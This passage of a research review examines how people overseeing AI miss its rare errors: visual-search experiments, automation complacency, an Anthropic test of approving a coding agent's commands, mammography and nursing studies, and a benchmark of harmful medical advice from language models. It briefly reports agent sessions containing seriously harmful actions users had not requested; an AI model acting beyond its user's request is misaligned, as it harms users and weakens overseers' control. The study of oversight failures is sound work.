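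A recent experiment provides evidence against the idea that the criterion is the main cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering predicted misses so well that, in most of the analyses, knowing how rare the targets were hardly improved the prediction. Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that rarity has no effect of its own, because the models that left it out performed only slightly better than those that included it.

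Their result is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis. Participants whose minds had wandered made more false alarms as well as more misses, which suggests that they became less sensitive rather than adopting a stricter criterion. Both may happen, and a target that appears one time in ten may be too common to show what happens when it appears one time in a thousand.

### Are the misses only slips?

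The main objection to the low-prevalence effect is that people may see the target but press the wrong key, because answering "no" becomes a habit after hundreds of empty pictures. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by letting half of their 20 participants take back their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
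|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants who could correct their answers still missed more targets when targets were rare, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses came from responding wrongly rather than from failing to see the target. They doubted that their result revealed much about radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, because their participants answered in under three seconds.

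Later experiments showed that slips only partly explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues warned participants who answered too fast, and other researchers made participants wait before answering, but participants still missed rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including forced slowing. Only one of the seven raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

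In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues asked 24 volunteers to look for cancer in breast X-rays and gave them a key to correct their answers. When 2% of the X-rays showed cancer, corrections cut the share of cancers missed from 18.5% to 10.2%. Low prevalence still had a large effect, because when 50% of the X-rays showed cancer, participants missed only 0.7% after corrections.

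Even a slip can do harm if nobody can undo it. A person who approves an AI agent's command and notices the problem half a second later may already have lost files.

### Very rare targets and expert searchers

Laboratories can't easily study targets that appear in far fewer than 1% of pictures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a person would have to search 20,000 pictures to encounter 20 targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* instead uses data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Over millions of searches, each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same amount, and players found very few of the rarest items.

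The participants were playing a game, so a missed grenade had no consequences. But the pattern held for each type of item separately, which is a concern for anyone checking an AI that makes several kinds of mistake. A reviewer who regularly finds typing errors may still be very poor at finding an overdose that occurs once in 20,000 cases.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw contained a cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. All six found seven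 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two sessions differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the test knew that they were in a study and that their answers would not affect any patient. This seems unlikely to have made them more careful than they were in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, but it may have made them more willing to report doubtful findings. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the test and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance.

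Other medical studies have found little or no effect. Gur and colleagues, for example, varied how common abnormalities were in a set of chest images and saw no change in how well readers distinguished abnormal images from normal ones. However, that measure does not capture changes in the criterion. Gur's group later reanalysed the data and found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in airport screeners and drivers as well as radiologists.

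### Prompts help where they appear

An AI that marks suspicious areas might help, since it shows people where to look. Kunar and colleagues tested this with another 24 volunteers. Cancers were present in 2% of the images. A red box, imitating the software that some radiologists use, surrounded 60% of the cancers. The box was in the wrong place for another 20% and absent for the remaining 20%.

| Prompt | Cancers missed |
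|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| No box | 25.8% |

Participants seem to have treated the absence of a box as evidence that the image was clear. When each situation is weighted by how often it occurred, they missed about 11.5% of cancers, compared with 10.2% for the earlier group, which had no prompts. So the boxes changed which cancers people missed but didn't reduce the total share missed. The comparison is rough, because the second group consisted of different people and searched five times as many images.

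In a harder version with several kinds of mass, a misplaced box did the most damage. At the same rarity, participants missed 24% of cancers when the box was in the wrong place, 16% when there was no box and 3% when it was right. (These were volunteers with a little training; clinicians who get wrong AI advice are the subject of the next section.)

### People look less often at a machine that works

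Sensitivity and criteria matter only once a person is looking at the system. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators with two kinds of task, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Operators also get less and less practice at taking over.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants, who were not pilots, used a flight simulator with three jobs: keeping the aircraft on track, managing its fuel and watching its engine instruments for faults. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants detected more than 70% of the faults when they did all three jobs by hand, but when automation took over the instruments, they detected far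 fewer of its failures. When watching the automation was their only job, they did very well, however reliable it was.

The last result distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, because the people with nothing else to do should have done worst if monotony had been the problem. Participants seem to have shifted their attention from monitoring, which rarely needed it, to tasks that always did. This fits with eye-tracking studies, in which operators look at the raw instrument data less often when automation is on.

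People are partly right to monitor a reliable AI less. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it. This is the checking rule applied to glances. If p falls, each glance prevents less harm, so a sensible operator looks less often. Researchers therefore tend to reserve the word "complacency" for monitoring below the level that the risk justifies, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Few experiments work out this level, so some of the people researchers call complacent may just be busy with other tasks.

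Keeping people attentive is not necessarily a good reason to make AI less reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand. People usually perform better overall with highly reliable aids, and an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than none, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes.

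It is also unclear what complacent people do with the attention they save. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that much of it goes to mind wandering, which would link complacency to the other two mechanisms. But in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), an experiment with 16 people, mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write and run code often ask a person to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well this works. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

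Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the risky command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses an AI classifier to block risky commands stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and it did equally well regardless of session length.

Testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. The check stopped 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and 800 that they approved. Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If people behave the same way when the check is running, adding a person would make very little difference.

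The decline from 17% to 5% could reflect any of the three mechanisms. Testers had been working longer, had learned that the prompts were harmless, and had a coding task that needed their attention. But even early in a session, about 83% approved the command, so fatigue can't be the main reason they approved it.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that the automated check works. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people might read more carefully if a command could delete their own work. Comparing checks also requires knowing how often each one stops safe commands, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The study's headline figures don't include that rate for the automated check.

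Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Real users approve 97% of these prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, which is perhaps more telling. Plans appear less often, and users are asked to judge the whole task. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well they detect danger. Many users have stopped checking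 shell commands individually, and 62% have at some point turned off the prompts or told the system not to ask again.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers may well read more carefully when they know the stakes are high, but the study doesn't show how many more mistakes they would catch.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when the mistakes are common. In the coding experiment with 36 people mentioned in the opening section, a third of the tasks contained a defect that the built-in tests didn't reveal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

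A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one. Still, if a single success can undo the effect of a failure, an AI that succeeds thousands of times in a row will give people little reason to stay alert. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display design made people faster and more confident at finding an agent's errors, but no more accurate.

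### The harm left after checking

A check removes d × p × L of the expected harm from each case, so the amount left is:

Harm left = p × (1 − d) × L

Suppose an AI fails in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the failures. In 100,000 cases there are 1,000 failures, of which 200 get through. A new model fails in 0.1% of cases, but the reviewers' catch rate drops to 14%, about the rate in Anthropic's test. Of its 100 failures, 86 get through. The new model fails a tenth as often, but the harm has fallen by a factor of only 2.3. If the reviewers had kept catching 80%, only 20 failures would have got through, and the harm would have fallen tenfold.

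The drop from 80% to 14% is an assumption, since nobody has followed the same reviewers through such a change. But the search experiments show how the two effects combine when targets become rarer.

| Experiment | Targets per 1,000 cases | Share missed | Targets missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 500, then 10 | 7%, then 30% | 35, then 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 500, then 20 | 10%, then 31% | 50, then 6 |
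| Evans and colleagues | 500, then 10 | 12%, then 30% | 60, then 3 |
| Kunar and colleagues, no prompts | 500, then 20 | 0.7%, then 10.2% | 3.5, then 2 |

Fewer targets meant fewer total misses in every case, but the benefit was sometimes small. When the volunteers in the last row had one twenty-fifth as many cancers to find, they still missed more than half as many as before.

Greater reliability raises the harm per case if the share of failures that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Reviewers who catch 80% of failures miss 20%, so the share they miss can grow at most fivefold, to 100%. Cutting the failure rate by more than a factor of five therefore reduces harm even if everyone stops checking, but a smaller cut might not. For example, if the failure rate halved from 1% to 0.5% and the catch rate fell from 80% to 14%, reviewers would miss 430 failures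 per 100,000 cases instead of 200.

Reviewers giving up does the most damage in systems where they had been catching the most failures. If reviewers who catch 95% of failures gave up, the share getting through would rise from 5% to 100%, which could cancel up to a twentyfold improvement in the AI's failure rate. A gradual decline, like the logarithmic pattern in the baggage game, is more realistic. For example, the catch rate might start at 95% and fall by 20 percentage points with each tenfold drop in failures.

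| Failures in 100,000 cases | Catch rate | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 500 | 89% | 55 |
| 100 | 75% | 25 |
| 10 | 55% | 4.5 |

As the AI improves, the harm rises slightly at first and then falls. Under this pattern, a small improvement increases the harm whenever reviewers miss less than b ÷ 2.3 of the failures, where b is the fall in the catch rate for each tenfold drop in the failure rate (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). If b is 20 percentage points, the harm starts to fall once reviewers miss more than about 8.7% of the failures.

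All of this assumes that the number of cases and the severity of each failure stay the same, but a better AI may change both. In the example where harm per case fell by a factor of 2.3, total harm would rise if people used the new model for more than 2.3 times as many cases, or for work in which each failure did more than 2.3 times the damage. A hospital might do the latter by moving an AI from appointment letters to prescriptions.

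Checks may also stop being worthwhile if reviewers catch fewer failures. Suppose 0.1% of cases contain a failure, each failure is an overdose that does 2,000 units of harm, and checking a case costs the equivalent of half a unit. Reviewers who catch 80% of the failures prevent 1.6 units of harm per case, so the check is well worth doing. If they catch only 14%, they prevent 0.28 units, which is less than the check costs. A manager who still believed the old figure of 80% would keep the check and expect 20% of the overdoses to reach patients, when 86% actually would.

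## What happens when clinicians use AI that is usually right?

Clinicians who use accurate AI usually do about as well as they would without it, or better. But they follow it when it is wrong on some cases they would have judged correctly alone, and overrule it on others where it is right. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists reading scans, and some comes from nurses whose software predicts which patients are about to deteriorate.

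### The first mammography software

Radiologists have had software to help them read mammograms (breast X-rays) since the US Food and Drug Administration approved a program in 1998. The program marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed attention. Early laboratory tests on selected mammograms were promising. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for using such software. By 2012 radiologists were using the software for 83% of the screening mammograms in a large group of American registries.

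The software didn't make radiologists more accurate. After seven American facilities installed it between 1998 and 2002, their biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but they found about as many cancers per 1,000 mammograms (4.15 before and 4.20 after). The software didn't help with digital mammograms either. From 2003 to 2009, radiologists at 66 facilities detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and raised false alarms about equally often. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected 83% of cancers with it and 90% without it. They may have used it on harder cases, so this isn't strong evidence that the software did harm. Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on it, with no measurable benefit.

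The software produced about 2,000 false alarms for each mark that pointed to a cancer. Mammograms without marks almost never contained a cancer, because cancers are rare in screening. Radiologists could reasonably learn to dismiss the marks and to find their absence reassuring. They were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them, much like the volunteers described earlier who missed more cancers when no red box appeared.

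In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane blames the software, how hospitals evaluated it, and how radiologists read images alongside it. Tests of the software alone could not have revealed the last two problems.

### A randomised trial of newer AI

Newer AI has done much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI system sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also gives the number of cancers the trial found at screening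 and reports a 44% fall in workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most for rare misses. When the AI and the radiologist both overlook a cancer, the mistake is discovered only if a doctor diagnoses the woman before her next screening, or within two years if she has no further screening. Some of these "interval cancers" were too small to see at screening or had not yet begun to grow. Every check missed the others, so their number is the trial's closest measure of the harm that remains after checking.

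Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group had an interval cancer, based on the reported rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless credits AI with the 12% reduction. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

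The AI group had about 75 more cancers detected at screening than the other group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by nearly as many. So most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding a slow cancer early may still save a life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble leads to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

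The remaining misses may have been less severe with AI. With it, 75 of the interval cancers were invasive and 38 were at a more advanced stage, compared with 89 and 48 without it. These differences could also be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively. Still, the trial measured how radiologists and AI performed together, so its results include the effect of any tendency to follow the AI's mistakes. Any such harm was not large enough to make the overall results worse.

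### How radiologists handle the AI's misses in practice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports what happened when radiologists and AI disagreed in everyday screening. Radiologists read 260,739 examinations with AI, which labelled 154,891 of them as normal. The radiologists sent 8,032 of these for further discussion anyway, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers.

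The software also had a safety net, which alerted radiologists when they judged a scan normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That was ten times as many diagnoses as came from radiologists doubting scans the software had labelled normal, with fewer than a third as many recalls.

Those doubts may also have led to fewer cancer detections once radiologists could see the AI's labels. In a comparison group without AI support, the software would have labelled 107,164 scans as normal. Radiologists sent about 5% of such scans for discussion in both groups, but found 23 cancers per 100,000 in the comparison group and 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. We would expect this if a "normal" label steered radiologists away from the few cancers that the AI had missed. But the rates are based on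 only 25 and 20 cancers, and the groups differed, with the software labelling a larger share of scans as normal in the AI group.

If the labels caused the whole gap, radiologists would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group without them. That is far fewer than the 204 cancers found after alerts, although a second radiologist might have found some of those anyway. On these numbers, a tool can make people worse at catching its rare mistakes and still leave patients better off.

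### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Experiments show a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
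|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so the same people relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

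Errors were common in this study, with 30% of the suggestions wrong. The inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% accuracy over the 40 cases, low enough for anyone to notice a problem. If only one suggestion in 1,000 had been wrong and they had responded in the same way, they would have averaged 79.6%, almost the same as with perfect advice. A hospital that tracked average accuracy would not have seen that its staff missed four in five of the AI's errors.

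These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a real commercial AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. The AI's errors weren't rare in this study either, since it was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

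False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's scan, readers correctly cleared her 39% of the time with the AI, but only 21% alone. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a scan where the scores were only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked it fell from six to two.

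The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one point over a 25-second reading. Pesapane attributes their misses to this difference, but it seems more likely that readers looked at much the same places and needed more evidence before disagreeing with the AI. If so, making them look longer may not help much.

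AuntMinnie quotes the researchers as advising developers to set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false alarm. That fits the expected-harm standard, but the researchers also warn against adding more marks, which slow readers down. Readers took 25 seconds on a scan with no marks and 34 seconds on one with at least four. Developers can't easily follow both pieces of advice unless the AI improves.

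### Nurses and predictions of patient risk

A mistaken prediction can also make a nurse misjudge an easy case. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They saw each patient's data alone, with the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both, and then rated their concern from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ratings to the others.

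Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. These percentages describe concern ratings, not missed emergencies, and the article doesn't give the formula. The score could be the gap between a nurse's ratings of emergencies and of other patients. If a nurse working alone gives emergencies a 7 and other patients a 4, the gap is 3 points. Doing 120% worse would make it −0.6, so the nurse would be slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies. If the score instead measures the size of the nurse's error, 120% worse means the error more than doubled.

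The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone. A team that combined human and AI judgment well would have got those cases right, but participants who saw misleading predictions mistook emergencies for ordinary cases and vice versa. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or had handed the decision to the AI.

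They conclude that hospitals should test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each group separately. A simplified calculation supports this recommendation. Suppose that a good prediction improves a nurse's performance by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 108%. Average performance improves as long as fewer than 36% of predictions are misleading. If only 1% are, the average gain is 58%, close to the 60% gain from an AI that never misleads. But the tool would still do more harm than good if each misled judgement mattered more than 55 times as much as each of the others.

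To decide whether to use a tool, a hospital needs to know how often each kind of case occurs and how severe a mistake would be, as well as the separate results. It can't work out the expected harm from the results alone, since any AI will look bad on cases chosen because it fails. Morey and colleagues admit that joint testing is slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone. Nearly all their participants were students, and no patient's life depended on the ratings.

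Some prediction tools already used in hospitals aren't very accurate. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. That means if one patient will develop sepsis and another won't, the model gives the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model like this can still be right about most patients, because most never develop sepsis. If 5% do, a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 95% of patients but miss every case of sepsis.

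It is also hard to tell whether such tools help patients. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, there are few rigorous trials of early-warning systems, many systems have had no effect on deaths, and some may lengthen stays in intensive care. Hospital records can make a correct prediction look wrong, because if an alert prompts a nurse to prevent an emergency, the record shows an alert with no emergency.

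### Clinicians who discount good advice

Other experiments found the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the probability of various diseases. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with five experienced specialists, yet its estimates didn't improve their average performance, while seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists used the estimates to some extent, but did better with them only when the AI was very confident or they were unsure, and did worse when the AI was unsure or they were already confident.

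A perfectly rational radiologist could not do worse on average with more information. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two errors. Radiologists give the AI's estimate too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. This error alone would only reduce the AI's benefit. Radiologists also treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray, and this can make them do worse.

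Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a certain shadow is nine times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability of disease at 50%. If the AI then reports an independent finding that is equally strong, the probability rises to 90%. But if the AI has detected the same shadow, the probability should stay at 50%, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice and arrives at 90% will be far too confident.

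These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while those in the mammography experiments often followed it when it was wrong. The same radiologist can make both mistakes by always moving halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, which is too little when the AI is right and too far when it is wrong. Telling them to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one mistake but worsen the other, so they need a way to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

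Because people combine the AI's estimate with their own judgment so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, depending on the AI's estimate. This saves time, and may lose little accuracy if radiologists seldom correct the AI. But nobody would catch the AI's errors in the cases it handles alone. Before adopting this approach, a hospital would need good evidence that the AI is rarely wrong about those cases and that its errors there are not the most severe ones.

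Knowing how well the AI performs doesn't seem to fix under-reliance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tested eight radiologists on scans for prostate cancer. With AI help, the radiologists did better than they had alone but worse than the AI alone, mainly because they rejected correct advice. Before a second round, the researchers showed each radiologist their own accuracy and the AI's. The radiologists then saw the AI's answer at the start of each case and followed it more often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A majority vote among the assisted radiologists beat the AI, which suggests that their individual mistakes partly cancelled out.

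Radiologists may discount AI in real screening too. In another Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI examined the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel of radiologists discussed every mammogram that at least one of the three had flagged. Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports how often the panel recalled women for further tests. The last column is the product of the other two.

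| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of flagged women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The panel recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged them as when only one radiologist had, but those it did recall were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Even counting the women it didn't recall, a flag from the AI alone was about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI than on one from a radiologist.

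The panel may still have been right, because the AI's flags may have been a mixture of obvious cancers and obvious false alarms that the panel sorted well. To find out, researchers would have to count the cancers that later appeared in women whose flags the panel dismissed. If those women had a higher cancer rate than the women recalled on a single radiologist's suspicion, the panel should have recalled more of them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* mentions that earlier results from the same trial had raised concerns that radiologists agreed too readily with some of the AI's false alarms and too seldom with its correct flags.

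### What carries over from experiments to practice

Experiments usually include far more cancers and AI errors than real screening does, which changes how people behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares decisions about the same 758 mammograms in ordinary screening and in an experiment. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer.

| | Share of cancers flagged | Share of healthy women cleared |
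|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening, no AI | 64% | 96% |
| Experiment, no AI | 84% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Radiologists flagged far more scans in the experiment than in ordinary screening, as one would expect from the low-prevalence effect, because cancer was more common in the experiment. The AI's developers had set its threshold for ordinary screening, so it flagged fewer scans than the radiologists did, and using it led them to flag fewer too. As a result, they missed more cancers with AI. In ordinary screening, however, radiologists were already flagging fewer cancers than the AI, so using it might have led them to miss fewer. Whether AI makes radiologists miss more or fewer cancers can therefore depend on how common cancer is in the test. The randomised Swedish trial, which took place in ordinary screening, did find that radiologists detected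 a larger share of cancers with AI.

The experiments on wrong advice probably show that skilled people often can't tell when an AI is wrong, even when it is wrong often enough to give them good reason to be suspicious. Rarer errors would give them less reason, so they could well catch a smaller share of them in practice. But Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong, and a real AI's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Taib and colleagues used a real AI's misses, so their figures are a better guide to the kinds of error that readers will face, though not to how often they will face them.

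Even a large fall in radiologists' detection rate for the cancers that an AI misses may do little total harm if the AI makes few mistakes. Suppose that rate falls from 71% to 39%, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers. If the AI misses one cancer in four, radiologists' detection rate for the other cancers must rise by about 11 percentage points to make up for the loss. If it misses one in 20, the rate needs to rise by only 1.7 points. This assumes that all the cancers are equally dangerous. If the AI tends to miss the most aggressive ones, the rise has to be larger.

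Sánchez observes that the evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials, while the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weaker designs. That is a good reason to give the benefits more weight. But the two kinds of evidence measure different things. Trials mostly compare averages, and an average can improve even while a few patients are harmed by mistakes that a clinician working without AI would have avoided.

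How a hospital uses AI also affects how rare targets are in the scans that radiologists read. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, whose work on rare targets appeared in the previous section, on using AI to remove the half of screening mammograms least likely to show cancer. If 0.4% of women screened have cancer, about 0.8% of those whose scans remain will have it. Radiologists might miss slightly fewer cancers, but 0.8% is still very rare, and nobody would look for cancers in the scans that the AI removed.

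Short experiments can't show how clinicians' skills change over years of using AI. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. If doctors lose skill this way, they will become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and a hospital relying on the catch rate it measured when it installed the system would overestimate how many they still catch.

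## Is doing without AI medical advice safer?

Doing without AI medical advice is safer only if the alternative does less expected harm. The alternative might be no advice, a family doctor working alone, or a specialist who is free next month. An AI that gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases is a poor substitute for a specialist who does so in 1%, but it may be better than a wait that seriously harms 10% of patients.

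### The NOHARM benchmark

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *First, do NOHARM* that one in five American doctors routinely asks a language model for a second opinion. To measure how dangerous the answers could be, they built a test from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 version of the test, NOHARM, has 100 cases in ten specialties and ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

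Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case, on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to a cancer drug infusion, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion.

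The AI systems made at least one error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. A control that recommended doing nothing did so in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

Doing nothing involves no harmful recommendations, so all of its 37% comes from omissions. Someone who takes "first, do no harm" literally might still prefer it, believing that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but they would have to think it much worse. Suppose a fifth of each system's dangerous cases came from harmful recommendations and the rest from omissions. Doing nothing would then be better than the worst system only if a harmful recommendation was at least 3.5 times as bad as a harmful omission. For the best system, it would have to be about 60 times as bad.

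The 37% applies to patients whose doctors had already decided to consult a specialist, and physicians then chose cases from that group partly for their clinical significance. Doing nothing is a much better option for most coughs than for these cases.

### What the severe-harm rates mean

No patient followed any of this advice. The rates measure how often an answer could have led to severe harm if someone had treated it as complete. A test that the answer left out might have come back normal, or the patient's doctor might have ordered it anyway. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of real clinical events.

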